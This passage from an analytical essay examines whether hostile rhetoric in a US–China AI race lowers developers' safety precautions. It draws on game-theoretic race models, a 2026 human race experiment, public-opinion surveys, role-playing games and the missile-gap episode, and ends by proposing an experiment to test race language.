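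2. It can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is enough to win. It then expects about s − Δ.

Cutting safety pays if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to se > Δ. The leader wants the highest s that does not tempt the follower to do this. That is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Some examples:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
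|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |

A larger lead and lower enmity both increase safety. Until safety reaches its maximum, halving the enmity raises it exactly as much as doubling the lead. Anthropic's claim that a lead allows for more safety therefore holds in this model, but the relevant lead is over the nearest rival, whatever its nationality.

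The critics' worry about hostility also holds, and greater hostility can cancel out the safety benefit of a longer lead. A lead of 0.3 with enmity of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.5. If chip controls lengthen the lead by half, to 0.45, but also anger the other side enough to raise enmity by half, to 0.9, the safety level is still 0.5.

### What words could change

Words can matter in this model only by changing enmity or what the teams believe. A chief executive who calls a Chinese lead a grave danger may be expressing enmity he already feels. In that case, milder wording would not change his own safety decisions.

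The model gives both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enters the derivation above. The leader's safety depends on how badly the follower wants to stop it from winning. If an American company leads and a Chinese one follows, reactions to American speeches in Beijing and Hangzhou matter much more than American politicians' reactions. If the follower is another American company, talk about China may not affect the result at all.

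Sharing profits can also reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same game to study a windfall clause, which is a promise by AI firms to share any extraordinarily large profits. A firm that will receive part of the winner's profits has less reason to mind losing, whatever its executives say about the winner.

Claims about the size of the lead could do damage even if enmity stays the same. Suppose the true lead is 0.45 and enmity is 1, but both teams believe the lead is only 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 when it could have chosen 0.45 without falling behind, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent instead of 55. People who exaggerate a rival's progress to win support for chip controls or subsidies may therefore make the leader less careful.

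Expectations about the rival's precautions also matter, for a reason the paper doesn't discuss. When enmity is below 1, the formula gives only the safest of several stable outcomes. If the leader expects the follower to take no precautions, it can choose a safety level no higher than its lead, Δ, because anything higher would let the follower win. The follower will lose anyway, so it gains nothing by changing its own safety level. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the risk can therefore be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. Lower enmity makes a safer outcome possible, but the teams also have to expect each other to be careful. Telling everyone that Chinese labs ignore safety could push the risk towards the top of that range, even if the claim were true.

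### More information, more rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less about one another. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. For two teams with µ = 1, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
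| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In the model, teams are always safest when they know nobody's strength, including their own. They then can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, whereas a team in close second that knows the gap can work out exactly how much safety to cut. When enmity is lower, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's strength than only their own, because a team that knows it is weak but not how strong its rivals are may cut corners even when it is well ahead of them.

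Real developers have partial information about their rivals. They can test one another's released models, but not the ones still inside the company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by letting rivals observe internal capabilities only after a delay, when the systems go into use. Until then, rumours can shape what developers believe about their rivals. A claim about DeepSeek's latest public model is fairly easy to test, but nobody could easily check whether China had the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman reportedly described to intelligence officials in 2017.

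The number of teams also matters. When e = 1, µ = 1 and every team knows every other team's capability, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 67 to 83 per cent, even if the extra teams are all in the same country. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even without hostility towards one another, and even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off.

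### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

In the models above, a disaster is only as bad as the worst loss to a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from an uncontrolled system can be much greater than 1. The model also includes the gap between the two states, their uncertainty about the technology and the winner's advantage, which depends partly on how hostile the states are.

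Four situations can result. Both states may prefer to pause whatever the other does, or both may race. They may each prefer a shared pause but fear that the other will cheat, in which case the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Or the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. This last case counts against the view that a rival will follow a cautious leader's example. Racing is most likely when the states are almost level. Pausing becomes more attractive if the winner gains less or if the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

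In this model, states act on the dangers they perceive. Saying that a hostile winner would dominate the world would therefore favour racing, because it increases the perceived advantage of winning. A pause would become more attractive if states were told that nobody may be able to control the technology, since that increases the perceived cost of a catastrophe. Amodei's September 2026 essay made both claims, and Trump responded only to the one about a hostile winner. The paper had not gone through peer review, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Still, its conclusion follows fairly directly from the assumption that a catastrophe can be worse than defeat, which is easier to defend than the opposite assumption.

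A model can also include hostility that has no effect on its result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". The paper concludes that both countries cut their work on alignment to the minimum because ψ is greater than zero. But they would do the same if ψ were zero, because each would still value its own capability, alignment would still slow the growth of that capability, and the payoff includes no penalty for disaster.

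### The 2026 race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race game for money. The design is based on *To regulate or not* (2019), a model in which unsafe developers move faster but may have a setback and lose everything they have earned.

In that earlier model, when one large prize at the end matters most, developers do better if they are all safe than if they are all unsafe once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/v, where v is the speed of unsafe development divided by the speed of safe development. But safe behaviour does not spread on its own until the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, developers will race against their common interest when the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence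 Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found in simulations that this problem shrinks when some developers have many more competitors than others, because a few well-connected developers can influence the rest.

The experiment analysed 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company and chose between two moves in every round:

- Safe moved the company forward by 1 step.
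- Unsafe moved it forward by 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

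Over a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 27 if the maximum risk was 60 per cent. People still chose Unsafe in 58 per cent of decisions after the first round.

Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their moves, but it did not. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The lower risk may explain the difference, but the three groups also played on different dates and had different mixes of nationalities, and the difference was no longer statistically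 significant once the researchers controlled for such factors.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high when their rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a different statistical model, which allowed for some pairs being riskier overall, the effect was about half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

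The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was just significant (p = 0.048) when the researchers controlled for a player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when they did not. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. It is therefore too strong to say that falling behind drives unsafe development, and the researchers themselves warn that these findings are exploratory and do not show cause and effect.

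The experiment also did not directly test the effect of hostile language, because the researchers did not vary it. They told all participants they were in a race for "technological supremacy", and the groups' instructions differed only in the maximum risk. The design also left little room for enmity as Armstrong and colleagues define it. A setback hurt only the winner, so a loser had no financial reason to care how careful the winner had been.

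It suggests that people respond to what a rival does more than to what the rival says. If that holds for AI companies, a rival's reckless release would do more damage than its reckless speech. Speeches might still matter when companies cannot see what their rivals are doing and have to guess.

Older evidence suggests that words alone can change how people play such games. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play a prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, with identical payoffs. About two-thirds cooperated when it was called the Community Game, and about one-third when it was called the Wall Street Game. Language probably affects AI companies less, because they know a great deal about their rivals, while players in a laboratory have little besides the game's name to guide them.

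### Messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested race language itself on about 2,000 American adults in 2018. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

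- a nationalist article, which quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China
- an article about the risks of an arms race, which quoted Elon Musk and warned of a catastrophic war
- an article about common humanity, which gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

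Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also asked whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

The nationalist article made little difference to support for either military investment or cooperation with China. Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, according to GovAI, but did not clearly raise support for cooperation. On average, people weakly agreed with both policies, and their answers on the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Many Americans apparently saw no contradiction between arming against China and cooperating with it, which is roughly Amodei's position.

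This is weak evidence that nationalist messages are harmless. All respondents had already read that an arms race was under way, so the nationalist article may have added little. The three articles also quoted different people. Two warned of the same war but only one of those changed opinions, which could be because of the speaker, the wording or chance. In 2018, before ChatGPT, few respondents could have had firm views about AI.

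A much larger recent survey also found little sign that the public wants to win the AI race whatever the risks. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations for their paper *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose regulations that put safety first than ones that put innovation first. This preference was strong in the United States but not statistically significant in China. People in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Educated, well-paid people in professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than others did, and AI executives and officials come mostly from this group.

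Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary what people read about a race, so they cannot show whether rivalry explains the lack of enthusiasm for international rules in the two leading countries. Experiments on other subjects show how to test this. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* describes an experiment in which Americans saw real warnings about China from randomly assigned sources, then reported their views on foreign policy and their feelings about the other party. The same method could show whether people respond differently to a warning about Chinese AI from a president, a general or the head of a company seeking a subsidy.

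### Role-playing games and the missile gap

Role-playing games come closer to real decisions. In Intelligence Rising, for example, people play the governments and AI companies of an imagined future and negotiate, spy and invest over several simulated years. Drawing on facilitators' experience of 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) reported that races made the simulated world less stable and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

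Some players had relevant expertise and, unlike a formula, they could surprise the organisers. But the organisers wrote the rules, including how dangerous the technology was, and did not run the same game with and without hostile language. The games are therefore good for finding out how an agreement might collapse, but much less useful for measuring the cause.

In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the United States was losing a missile race with the Soviet Union. In October 1957 the Soviets had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a warhead. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest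 estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which put the United States ahead.

Fear of a surprise missile attack, which could destroy bombers on the ground, led the Air Force to keep some of them in the air with nuclear weapons on board. In January 1961, one of these planes broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding. The race continued after the correction. Kennedy expanded the American missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built hundreds of its own.

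This looks like the example in which both teams underestimate the leader's advantage, except that Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had and exaggerated to frighten the Americans. The Americans' false belief came from his boasts, Soviet secrecy, cautious intelligence officers, a supplier that stood to gain and an election campaign, so it is impossible to say how much the phrase "missile gap" contributed. The case also qualifies the finding that information makes races more dangerous. The teams in that model are either ignorant or correct, whereas the Americans were mistaken, and better information should have calmed them.

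### The missing experiment

The prisoner's dilemma with two names is the most direct test of language, because the researchers changed only the game's name and observed how people played, but it did not involve AI. Zhang and Dafoe's survey comes next. It used arguments that developers and politicians really make, but it measured the opinions of people who do not decide when to release a model. Fernández Domingos and Han measured something much closer to a safety decision but did not vary the language. In the missile gap and the role-playing games, the effects of language are hard to separate from those of money, secrecy and many other factors. The formal models are the weakest evidence about language, because the modelers choose the level of enmity, but the models are the best guide to what an experiment should measure.

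None of these studies varied the description of an AI race and then measured how carefully the racers behaved. The 2026 experiment would be easy to adapt to do this. Every pair would face the same payoffs and risks, but each of three groups would read different instructions. One group would read that a hostile country is close behind and that the winner will dominate the world. Another would read about two companies developing the same technology, with no mention of a race. The third would read the hostile version along with a warning that the technology could harm everyone.

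A disaster would have to cost both players money, so that they would weigh their dislike of losing against a shared danger. Before the first round, the researchers would ask each player how bad it would be if the other side won safely, how far ahead they thought the other side was, and how careful they expected it to be. If the hostile instructions led to more Unsafe moves, the answers would help the researchers tell whether enmity or mistaken beliefs were responsible.

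The experiment would need about 175 pairs for each version of the instructions, as many as the 2026 experiment had in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest effect (0.3 standard deviations).

It would also need different players, since members of the public playing for £2 may not behave like the head of an AI company. Researchers could give employees of AI developers, and the officials who oversee them, a short description of a model that is ready for release except for one unfinished safety test. The description would say that a competitor is two months behind, naming DeepSeek for some readers and another American company for others. Half of each group would also read a paragraph about the contest between democracies and autocracies. Everyone would then decide how long to delay the release. If the competitor's name and the extra paragraph made no difference, commercial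 pressure would be the more likely cause of hasty releases, and gentler language about China would do little to prevent them.
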